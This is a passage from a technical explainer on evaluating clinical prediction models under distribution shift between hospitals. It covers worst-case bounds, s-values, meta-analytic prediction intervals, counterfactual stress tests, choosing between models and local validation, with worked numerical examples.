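Random guessing would give an error of 0.5, so all three classifiers that had access to colour did worse than chance. Their errors on standard benchmarks are much lower because a benchmark tests them on one held-out population, whereas this search looks for the population that gives the highest error. Jalaldoust and colleagues also alternated the search with retraining. After three rounds, the resulting classifier made little use of colour and had a worst-case error of about 0.25.

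These figures are more believable than the 0.18 in the two-site example, because there is much less to search for. Everything except the colour mechanism is the same at the sources, so the only unknowns are how often each of the two classes of digit is red. The worst case is

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\max_c\,\text{error}(y,c)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $c$ the colour. An analyst could calculate it from a table of the classifier's source errors by class and colour, without a neural network. The same formula gave the 22% worst case in the earlier example of test ordering, with disease status in place of the digit's class and the test in place of colour. Putting a square on test ordering thus amounts to letting it change without any limit on the size of the shift.

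### Limited shifts in linear models

*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* instead limits the size of the shift, but assumes that the outcome depends linearly on the covariates and that sites differ only in amounts added to the covariates. An unrecorded cause can affect both covariates and outcome, so an ordinary regression coefficient may not equal the covariate's true effect. The data determine that effect only in directions in which the source sites differ.

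Suppose a model predicts the logarithm of length of stay, in standardised units, from creatinine and lactate. The source hospitals differ in average creatinine but not in average lactate. From their data, the analyst can determine that the true effect of creatinine is 0.6, but cannot determine the true effect of lactate. If the analyst assumes that the squares of the two effects add up to at most 1, then lactate's effect lies between −0.8 and 0.8.

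Now suppose the model gives lactate a coefficient of 0.5, and average lactate at the new hospital is one standard deviation higher. The predictions rise by 0.5, while the outcome could fall by 0.8. This gap of 1.3 adds 1.69 to the average squared error. A model that ignored lactate would face a gap of at most 0.8, which adds 0.64. In general, the worst-case risk is

$$\gamma'\big(c+\lVert b_{\text{new}}\rVert\big)^2+\gamma\,(\beta_{\text{seen}}-b)^\top M\,(\beta_{\text{seen}}-b)+R_0(b)$$

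where $b$ contains the model's coefficients and $R_0(b)$ is its risk at a reference site. The middle term covers shifts in directions already seen among the sources. $M$ describes those shifts, $\gamma$ limits their squared size, and $\beta_{\text{seen}}$ is the part of the true effects that the data determine. The first term covers shifts in new directions, up to a squared size of $\gamma'$. There, $b_{\text{new}}$ is the model's coefficients in those directions and $c$ is the largest true effect the assumptions allow, 0.8 in the example. Without an assumed limit on the true effects, $c$ and the worst-case risk would be infinite.

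Whether to use lactate therefore depends on the size of the shift. If including it lowers the risk at the reference site from 0.6 to 0.5, the model with lactate has the lower worst-case risk for shifts of up to about 0.31 standard deviations. The paper proves that, for large enough shifts, the best model does not use the new directions at all.

The paper tests this on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The researchers predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. They trained each model on normal cells and on cells in which one of those three genes had been disabled, then tested it on mixtures that included cells with a different gene disabled. When the test cells had only the change seen in training, anchor regression and a related method did best. When some cells had a new change, these methods did worse than ordinary regression, while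 a model trained to minimise the formula above stayed relatively stable. The experiment supports using the formula to choose a model, but it does not test whether the actual error in a new population would stay within a reported worst-case risk.

The linear theory assumes that the added amounts do not act directly on the outcome or on unrecorded causes. This is a serious gap for clinical use, because the theory does not cover a hospital whose patients are frailer in ways its records do not show.

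### Ranges for comparing decisions

Partial transportability can also help choose between treatments. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, use source data to narrow the range of possible success rates for each action before anyone tries it at the target. In one simulated task, the source experiment assigned treatment $B$ and recorded treatment $A$ without assigning it. Only the mechanism that determines $A$ may differ at the target.

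Among source cases assigned $B$, 29.65% did not have $A$ and had a good outcome. Another 49.75% had $A$, and nobody knows how they would have done without it. By the same reasoning as in Manski's bounds, the success rate of giving $B$ without $A$ is between 29.65% and 79.4%.

| Action | Range for success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither treatment | 16.75% to 100% |
| $B$ only | 29.65% to 79.4% |
| $A$ only | 83.25% to 100% |
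| Both treatments | 29.35% to 79.6% |

Most of these ranges are too wide to predict the outcome, but they still narrow the options. Giving $A$ alone succeeds at least 83.25% of the time, which is enough to rule out both options that include $B$ without trying them. Similarly, a hospital could reject one prediction model in favour of another if the second model's worst-case performance were better than the first model's best-case performance.

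The 2026 paper by Park and Lee corrects the assumptions of a proposition that supports the general version of these bounds. It also replaces the learning algorithm's original performance guarantee and numerical results. These changes do not affect the four ranges above, because those follow from the counting argument alone.

### How much depends on the diagram

These bounds depend on the diagram being correct, and a small change to the diagram can change them greatly. In the stroke example, deleting one two-headed arrow reduced a range of 0 to 95.75% to a single value of 18.6%. The data from the two sites fit both diagrams, so they can't show whether the arrow belongs there. Doctors do not always record their reasons for prescribing, so leaving such an arrow out of a medical diagram requires a good argument.

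Leaving out a square is just as hard to justify. Park and Lee warn that a variable can have the same distribution at two sites even though its mechanism differs. For example, hospitals A and B might both have a sepsis rate of 8% because B's patients are frailer but its infection control is better. An analyst who is unsure can add a square, which can only widen the range, but if every variable has one, the source data provide no information about the target.

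A square also allows changes that are too extreme. In the worst case for the coloured digits, the relation between colour and class reverses completely. A classifier that used only colour would be wrong about 10% of images at one source and 20% at the other. Its error would rise to about 100% after a complete reversal, but only to 50% if colour became uninformative. Clinicians can often rule out a complete reversal, but they cannot express that in a diagram. An analyst could rule it out by adding limits to the search, such as the earlier limits on the log-odds of testing.

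The method is also harder to apply to the kind of model a hospital would need it for. With a few discrete variables, the analyst can draw the diagram and calculate the bound exactly. But a real sepsis model may use dozens of continuous measurements, and the analyst would then have to group their values into categories or rely on the neural search. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that needing a diagram restricts their approach to a narrow class of problems, and that images and text are difficult to reason about causally. They suggest extending the approach to partly known diagrams.

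None of these researchers computed a bound from patient records. Jalaldoust and colleagues include two medical examples, both simulated. In one, the task is to predict Alzheimer's disease at a hospital with no data, where the mechanism for blood pressure may differ. Models that used blood pressure did no better than chance in the worst case, while a model that used a symptom of the disease did better. The sepsis study by Subbaswamy and colleagues is the closest to a clinical application, and it also relied on causal assumptions but did not use this method.

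## How large a shift to allow and how to act on the result

A worst-case bound depends heavily on the size of the shift it allows. In the earlier example, increasing the KL radius raised the same model's worst-case error rate from 15% to 50%, and the source data give no reason to choose one radius over the other.

Many formulas for choosing a radius are designed to account for sampling error. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), for example, describes Wasserstein radii that make the set large enough to contain, with high confidence, the population that supplied the sample. These radii shrink as the sample grows, so they don't indicate how much another hospital's population may differ.

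Clinicians can help decide how large a shift to allow if the analyst asks about quantities they see in practice, such as the testing rates in the sepsis study or the prevalence that determines the size of an exponential tilt. But they can only set limits on the changes they think of, so analysts also look at how much hospitals have differed in the past.

### Past differences between hospitals

Suppose a model's error rates at five hospitals are 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16%, and a sixth hospital wants to use it. If nothing known in advance sets the sixth hospital apart, each of the six is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the sixth has an error rate above 16% is one in six. With $k$ past hospitals the chance is $1/(k+1)$, so an analyst needs 19 of them to reduce it to 5%. The same reasoning applies to the size of each hospital's shift from a fixed source hospital. Comparing every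 pair of hospitals gives more shifts (ten from five hospitals) but doesn't increase $k$.

Past variation therefore doesn't strictly bound future variation, even under ideal conditions. The calculation also gives no limit on how far above 16% the sixth hospital could be.

Leaving out one hospital at a time gives a rough idea of how far the error rate at a new hospital might exceed the bound. The analyst sets the size of the shift from the remaining hospitals, calculates the bound, and checks it against the hospital left out. If the bound is simply the worst error rate among the others, it fails only for the hospital with a 16% error rate, which exceeds it by 4 points. With so few hospitals, the size of the miss is more informative than the success rate, because this rule always fails at the worst hospital. Leaving out one group at a time can still make the allowed shift too small. In the earlier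 intensive-care study of anchor regression, leaving out one database at a time gave shift sizes that were too small for the most dissimilar hospitals.

An analyst can also choose test hospitals that differ from the training hospital in a particular way. In their eICU experiments, Ulichney and Coston trained a model at one hospital and tested it at a hospital with younger patients, another with older patients and a third with more white patients. They used a hospital with roughly average demographics as a comparison without covariate shift.

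Sampling error can make past differences in performance look too large. If a model's true error rate is 10% at two hospitals and each contributes 200 patients, the observed rates will typically differ by about 3 points. The largest of several such differences will be larger, so the analyst should estimate the sampling error and remove it before setting a radius.

The more serious problem is that a new hospital rarely comes from the same group as the hospitals that supplied the data. Hospitals that share data may be larger or better equipped than those that don't. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a study of cancer prognosis, attributes differences between centres to standards of care, case mix, intensity of follow-up and unmeasured biology. Standards of care change over time, so future differences between hospitals may not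 resemble past ones. Data from multiple hospitals are also scarce, and *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* describes eICU as a rare public dataset covering several hospitals.

### The smallest shift that overturns the conclusion

An analyst who can't defend any particular size can report how large a shift would have to be to change the conclusion. The robustness certificate does this with subpopulation shares. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, use KL divergence. They look for the nearest population in which a quantity of interest, such as a treatment effect, falls to zero, and define

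$$s=\sup_{T}\ e^{-\mathrm{KL}(T,S)}\quad\text{over populations } T \text{ where the quantity is zero}$$

An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough, and an s-value near 0 means that even a large one is not. For a prediction model, the quantity can be the average loss minus the highest acceptable loss $c$. The search over populations then reduces to a problem with one unknown:

$$s=\inf_{\lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{\lambda(\ell-c)}\big]$$

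For a 10% error rate and an acceptable rate of 20%, the minimum is at $\lambda$ = 0.81 and the s-value is 0.957. This is $e^{-0.044}$, where 0.044 is the KL radius found earlier for the same two error rates.

Datasets with the same p-value can have different s-values. Gupta and Rothenhäusler calculate the s-value for Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with almost identical regression lines but very different scatter plots. The slope is 0.5 and the p-value is 0.002 in all four, but the s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0.

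They also define a version of the s-value in which only chosen variables may shift. To calculate it, the analyst replaces the loss in the formula with the conditional risk given those variables. In the earlier example, five equally large strata had error rates of 5, 5, 10, 10 and 30%. With an acceptable rate of 20%, the s-value is 0.974 if everything may shift but 0.741 if only the mix of strata may. In the nearest unacceptable mix, the worst stratum makes up 55% of patients, up from 20%. The analyst should report this mix along with the s-value, because clinicians can judge whether the mix is plausible much more easily than they can interpret 0.741.

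Gupta and Rothenhäusler expect analysts to use s-values mainly for ranking. For those who want a threshold, they suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but note that the threshold should depend on the shift expected between settings. The 0.6 threshold works badly for error rates when the whole distribution may shift. A model with a 10% error rate has an s-value of 0.6 if the highest acceptable error rate is 50%. Any stricter limit gives a higher s-value, so the model would count as unstable.

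For measures that are not averages, such as AUROC, the search can stop at a population that is not the nearest one. The s-value is then too low and the model looks more stable than it is.

### Predicting hidden shift from visible shift

It would be useful if the covariate shift that a hospital can measure indicated the size of the conditional shift that it can't.

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler compared covariate shift with conditional shift in 680 studies at 65 sites, from two projects in which many research teams repeated the same social-science experiments. Adjusting for covariates did not remove the differences between sites, but the remaining conditional shift was usually no stronger than the covariate shift. This pattern appeared only when the researchers used standardised measures, which divide a change in an average by the standard deviation of whatever is being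 averaged.

They explain the pattern with a model of random shifts. Suppose many small, unrelated influences make each kind of person slightly more or less common at a new site. The average of any variable $\phi$ then changes by roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_T[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_S[\phi]\approx\delta\,\mathrm{sd}_S(\phi)\,Z$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal random number and $\delta$ is the same for every variable. An analyst can estimate $\delta$ from the covariates and apply it to the part of the loss that they do not explain.

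The random model usually gives much narrower ranges than a worst case. Suppose a new hospital differs from the source by 0.1 standard deviations on each of 20 uncorrelated covariates, and the covariates barely predict the model's errors. With a source error rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the loss is 0.3, so a 95% range extends about 6 percentage points on either side. A chi-squared set that includes this hospital needs a radius of at least 20 × 0.1², or 0.2, which allows an error rate of 23%. The worst case is higher because it assumes that the whole shift, across all 20 covariates, increases errors. In the replication data, worst-case intervals contained the true values but were much wider than intervals based on the random model.

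The pattern may not extend to hospitals. The research teams followed common protocols, whereas hospitals differ because of deliberate choices about testing and treatment. In the sepsis study, the two hospitals' shares of female patients differed by 0.06 standard deviations, but their lactate testing rates differed by 0.38. An analyst who used the difference in sex to predict the difference in testing would have underestimated it by a factor of about six.

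*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) combines the two views of shift by treating part of the difference between populations as systematic, correcting for that part with covariates, and treating the rest as random. It also warns that a fitted density ratio can fit random fluctuations in the covariates, which makes the estimate noisier. This division suits hospitals better than treating the whole shift as random, but the effect of a new testing policy that is not reflected in the covariates would still be treated as random.

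### Hospitals as random draws

Meta-analysts who combine results from several hospitals usually treat the hospitals themselves as random draws from a common distribution. A random-effects model estimates the average performance and how much it varies between hospitals. A prediction interval then gives the range in which a new hospital's performance should fall. If each hospital has enough patients for sampling error to be negligible, the 95% interval is

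$$\bar x\ \pm\ t_{k-1}\,\hat\tau\,\sqrt{1+1/k}$$

where $\bar x$ and $\hat\tau$ are the mean and standard deviation of the results from $k$ hospitals, and $t_{k-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom.

The five error rates above have a mean of 11% and a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the interval runs from 1.4% to 20.6%. Its upper end is well above the worst observed rate of 16%. With 20 hospitals and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from 4.2% to 17.8%. The formula assumes that hospital results follow a normal distribution, and five hospitals are too few to check this.

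A prediction interval refers to a hospital chosen at random, whereas a worst-case bound covers every population in its set and doesn't indicate how likely the worst one is. This difference matters to a company that sells a model to 500 hospitals, because about a dozen of them will have error rates above the upper limit of a 95% prediction interval even if the interval is exactly right. For a single hospital that resembles those already studied, the prediction interval is usually more informative, because the worst population in a set may never occur.

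### Tests against real shifts

An analyst can also simulate a particular change, instead of choosing how large a shift to allow, and measure how the model performs under it. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this for medical images in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained a generative model to redraw a patient's X-ray as if it had come from a different scanner or from a patient of the other recorded sex, while largely preserving the anatomy. They then compared classifiers' performance on the redrawn images with their performance on real images from the other scanner or sex.

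| Shift | Direction of change correct | Correlation with real change |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 100% | 0.93 |
| Recorded sex, chest X-rays | 83% | 0.85 |
| Scanner and sex together, chest X-rays | 100% | 0.95 |
| Scanner, mammograms | 96% | 0.69 |

Simple alterations such as blurring or extra contrast did much worse. On chest X-rays, none had a correlation above about 0.47. In most comparisons, the redrawn images also predicted the size of the change more accurately. For classifiers moved to Philips scanners, the predicted change in average precision (a summary of precision across thresholds) was off by 0.017 on average, compared with at least 0.041 for the simple alterations. For mammograms, however, the redrawn images understated the drop. On one of the three scanners, they were barely more accurate than the simple alterations.

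The high correlations may reflect differences between scanners more than differences between classifiers. In the chest X-ray scanner test, nine classifiers were moved to one manufacturer's scanners and did worse on average, while nine were moved the other way and did better. If every classifier had matched its group's average, the difference between the two groups alone would have given a rank correlation of 0.53. The actual rank correlation was 0.49. The redrawn images may therefore be good for predicting which scanner will lower performance but of little help in choosing a classifier for it.

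Stammel and colleagues also made the test easier by matching the prevalence of each diagnosis in the real images to that in the original ones. Their generative model was trained on images from the target scanners, so a hospital could use the method for a scanner already in use elsewhere, without needing diagnoses for those images, but not for one that nobody has used yet.

An analyst can also simulate the wrong change. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded listening can fall because customers are listening less or because a fault in the data pipeline has replaced some of their activity with zeros. Reweighting assumes that the customers have changed. A method based on optimal transport, which matches new records to old ones and copies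 the old outcomes, assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity.

| What actually changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

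Each method was accurate when its assumption was right, but worse than doing nothing when the assumption was wrong. A hospital could face the same ambiguity if lactate results became rarer, because clinicians might be ordering fewer tests or the laboratory's data feed might have failed. If the feed had failed, an analysis that assumed clinicians were ordering fewer tests would still be wrong, however large a shift in the testing rate it allowed.

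Leest and colleagues propose recreating both kinds of change in old data with known outcomes. In 12 public datasets with simulated missing data, the average error in F1 was 2.6 points with this method, 4.0 with reweighting and 4.8 with no adjustment. But the researchers gave the method the same faults they had introduced into the data. In a 12-week illustration with the streaming data, the method missed a sharp fall in performance that none of those faults had caused.

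### Choosing between two models

Hospitals often need to choose between models, and calculating each model's worst case separately is a poor guide to the difference in their performance. Suppose the population can be any mix of emergency arrivals and long-stay inpatients, and two models have these error rates.

| | Emergency arrivals | Long-stay inpatients | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
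| Model 1 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 2 points |
| Model 2 | 28% | 28% | 28% | 18 points |

The worst cases differ by only 2 points, but Model 1 can be up to 18 points better. Overlapping ranges can mislead in the opposite way. If one model's error rate is 2 points lower than another's at every hospital, but both rates vary by 20 points between hospitals, their ranges still overlap almost completely.

An analyst can compare two models by treating the difference between their losses on each patient as a single loss. All the methods for average loss then apply to it, because both models are evaluated on the same population. In this example, Model 1 is better at any hospital where fewer than 90% of patients are long-stay. If 20% of patients in the source are long-stay, the patient mix must shift by a KL divergence of 1.15 to reverse the ranking, which gives an s-value of 0.32.

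The last two columns of the table correspond to two decision rules. A hospital using the minimax rule picks Model 2, which has the lowest worst-case error. Regret is how much worse a model does than the best available model in the same population. A hospital using the minimax-regret rule picks Model 1, which has the smallest maximum regret.

Minimax regret seems the better choice here, since Model 2's error rate is at most 2 points lower than Model 1's but can be 18 points higher. The minimax rule gives great weight to populations in which every model does badly, even if the choice of model hardly matters there. But minimax regret depends on which models are compared. Suppose a third model has an error rate of 50% for emergency arrivals and 5% for long-stay inpatients. The largest regrets become 25 points for Model 1, 23 for Model 2 and 40 for Model 3. The hospital would switch from Model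 1 to Model 2 because of a model that it doesn't choose. A hospital that uses this rule should therefore compare only models it would seriously consider, or at least check whether removing one changes the choice.

Both rules also depend on the uncertainty set. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which a decision optimised for one set is less robust under another set than the ordinary decision, which ignores shifts. The paper recommends plotting average performance against sensitivity to shifts for a range of set sizes. A hospital could use this plot to see how much average performance it would give up for each gain in robustness.

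### When a hospital must ration care

When a hospital uses predictions to decide who gets a limited treatment, the quality of those decisions matters more than the accuracy of the predictions. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, give the example of an emergency room with two types of patient. Outcomes for the first type are hard to predict, but these patients almost never need the treatment. The model is moderately accurate for the second type, whose needs vary widely. The worst shift for accuracy fills the emergency room with the first type, although mistakes about them hardly matter. A surge of the second type would lower accuracy less but make it much harder to give the treatment to the right people.

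Patients also compete for treatment, so the harm from an error depends on who else arrives that day. A rough ranking is good enough if a hospital has ten treatments and only two patients need one, but if 30 need one, each treatment given to somebody who doesn't need it deprives a patient who does. Arrivals are also not independent, since respiratory infections tend to bring in many similar patients at once. Ren and colleagues therefore allow shifts in both the mix of days and the mix of patients within each day.

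They tested the idea on US census data, treating each state as a group in which officials had to allocate limited help. In one task, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The loss compared how much help reached the right people with how much would have reached them under perfect information. On average, the shift that most reduced accuracy produced only 14% of the allocation loss under the worst shift for allocation, so an official who checked only accuracy would have thought the programme far safer than it was.

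That gap may be a different size in hospitals, because it depends on the model, the amount of help available and the shifts allowed. The search for the worst allocation is also approximate. On groups of eight people, small enough to compare with a standard solver, it usually reached over 80% of the solver's value and always more than 60%. If the search also missed the worst allocation in the main experiment, the true gap was larger.

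### Collecting outcomes locally

A hospital can often avoid much of this uncertainty by checking the model on its own patients. If the model is right for 90% of a random sample of 200 local patients, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{200}}=0.042$$

or about 4 points either way. This calculation needs no assumption about how the hospital differs from the source. By comparison, the hospital in the earlier example where a fifth of patients resembled nobody at the source had a range of 72% to 92%, even after assuming conditional transportability for everyone else.

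Two hundred patients are far too few to estimate sensitivity if the outcome is rare. The next table gives approximate margins of error, in percentage points, for an accuracy of 90% and a sensitivity of 80%.

| Patients in sample | Accuracy | Sensitivity, 10% prevalence | Sensitivity, 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±4 | ±18 | Only about 4 cases |
| 1,000 | ±2 | ±8 | ±18 |
| 5,000 | ±1 | ±4 | ±8 |

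The hospital can use its reviewers' time better by sampling more heavily from patients with high predictions and weighting the results to correct for this. Finding missed cases among the many patients with low predictions still takes a lot of their time.

A local sample also takes time. For a model that predicts sepsis within a day, a hospital can run the model for a few weeks without showing clinicians its predictions, then compare them with what happened. For ten-year mortality, it would have to rely on records of patients seen at least ten years ago. The sample must be random, or at least have known sampling probabilities, because patients whose outcomes are easy to find may differ from the rest. The sample describes the hospital only during the period sampled, so a bound on performance under later shifts can still be useful, with the local patients as the new source population.

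Local outcomes can also help to adapt a model. In *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025) study how to combine a small labelled sample from the target population with a large one from the source. If the mechanism that produces the outcome is the same in both places and the analyst knows its direct causes, the bound on the error shrinks as the source sample grows. If the mechanism differs, the bound shrinks only as the number of local patients grows. Their theory assumes that variables share no unrecorded causes. They also show how to use local data to choose between candidate predictors built from source data. A hospital that does this needs further patients to evaluate the chosen predictor, because the best score among many candidates is usually too optimistic.

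### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, recommends that researchers report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and describe variation between hospitals if they examined it. It does not call for a worst-case bound or a sensitivity analysis of conditional transportability.

US rules are still developing. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that let a company get advance approval for specified changes to an AI device. Such a plan could include recalibrating a model with outcomes from a new hospital. Broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use, including what companies should submit for approval, is on the B-list of final guidance topics in an FDA agenda. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical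 robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. In August, the FDA (2026) sought comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before they reach the market and monitor them afterwards.

A company could calculate the worst-case bound for several sizes of shift and publish the most flattering one, unless it fixes the size in a protocol before seeing the results. It would have less room to do this if it reported the bound at every size, along with the smallest shift that makes the model unacceptable.
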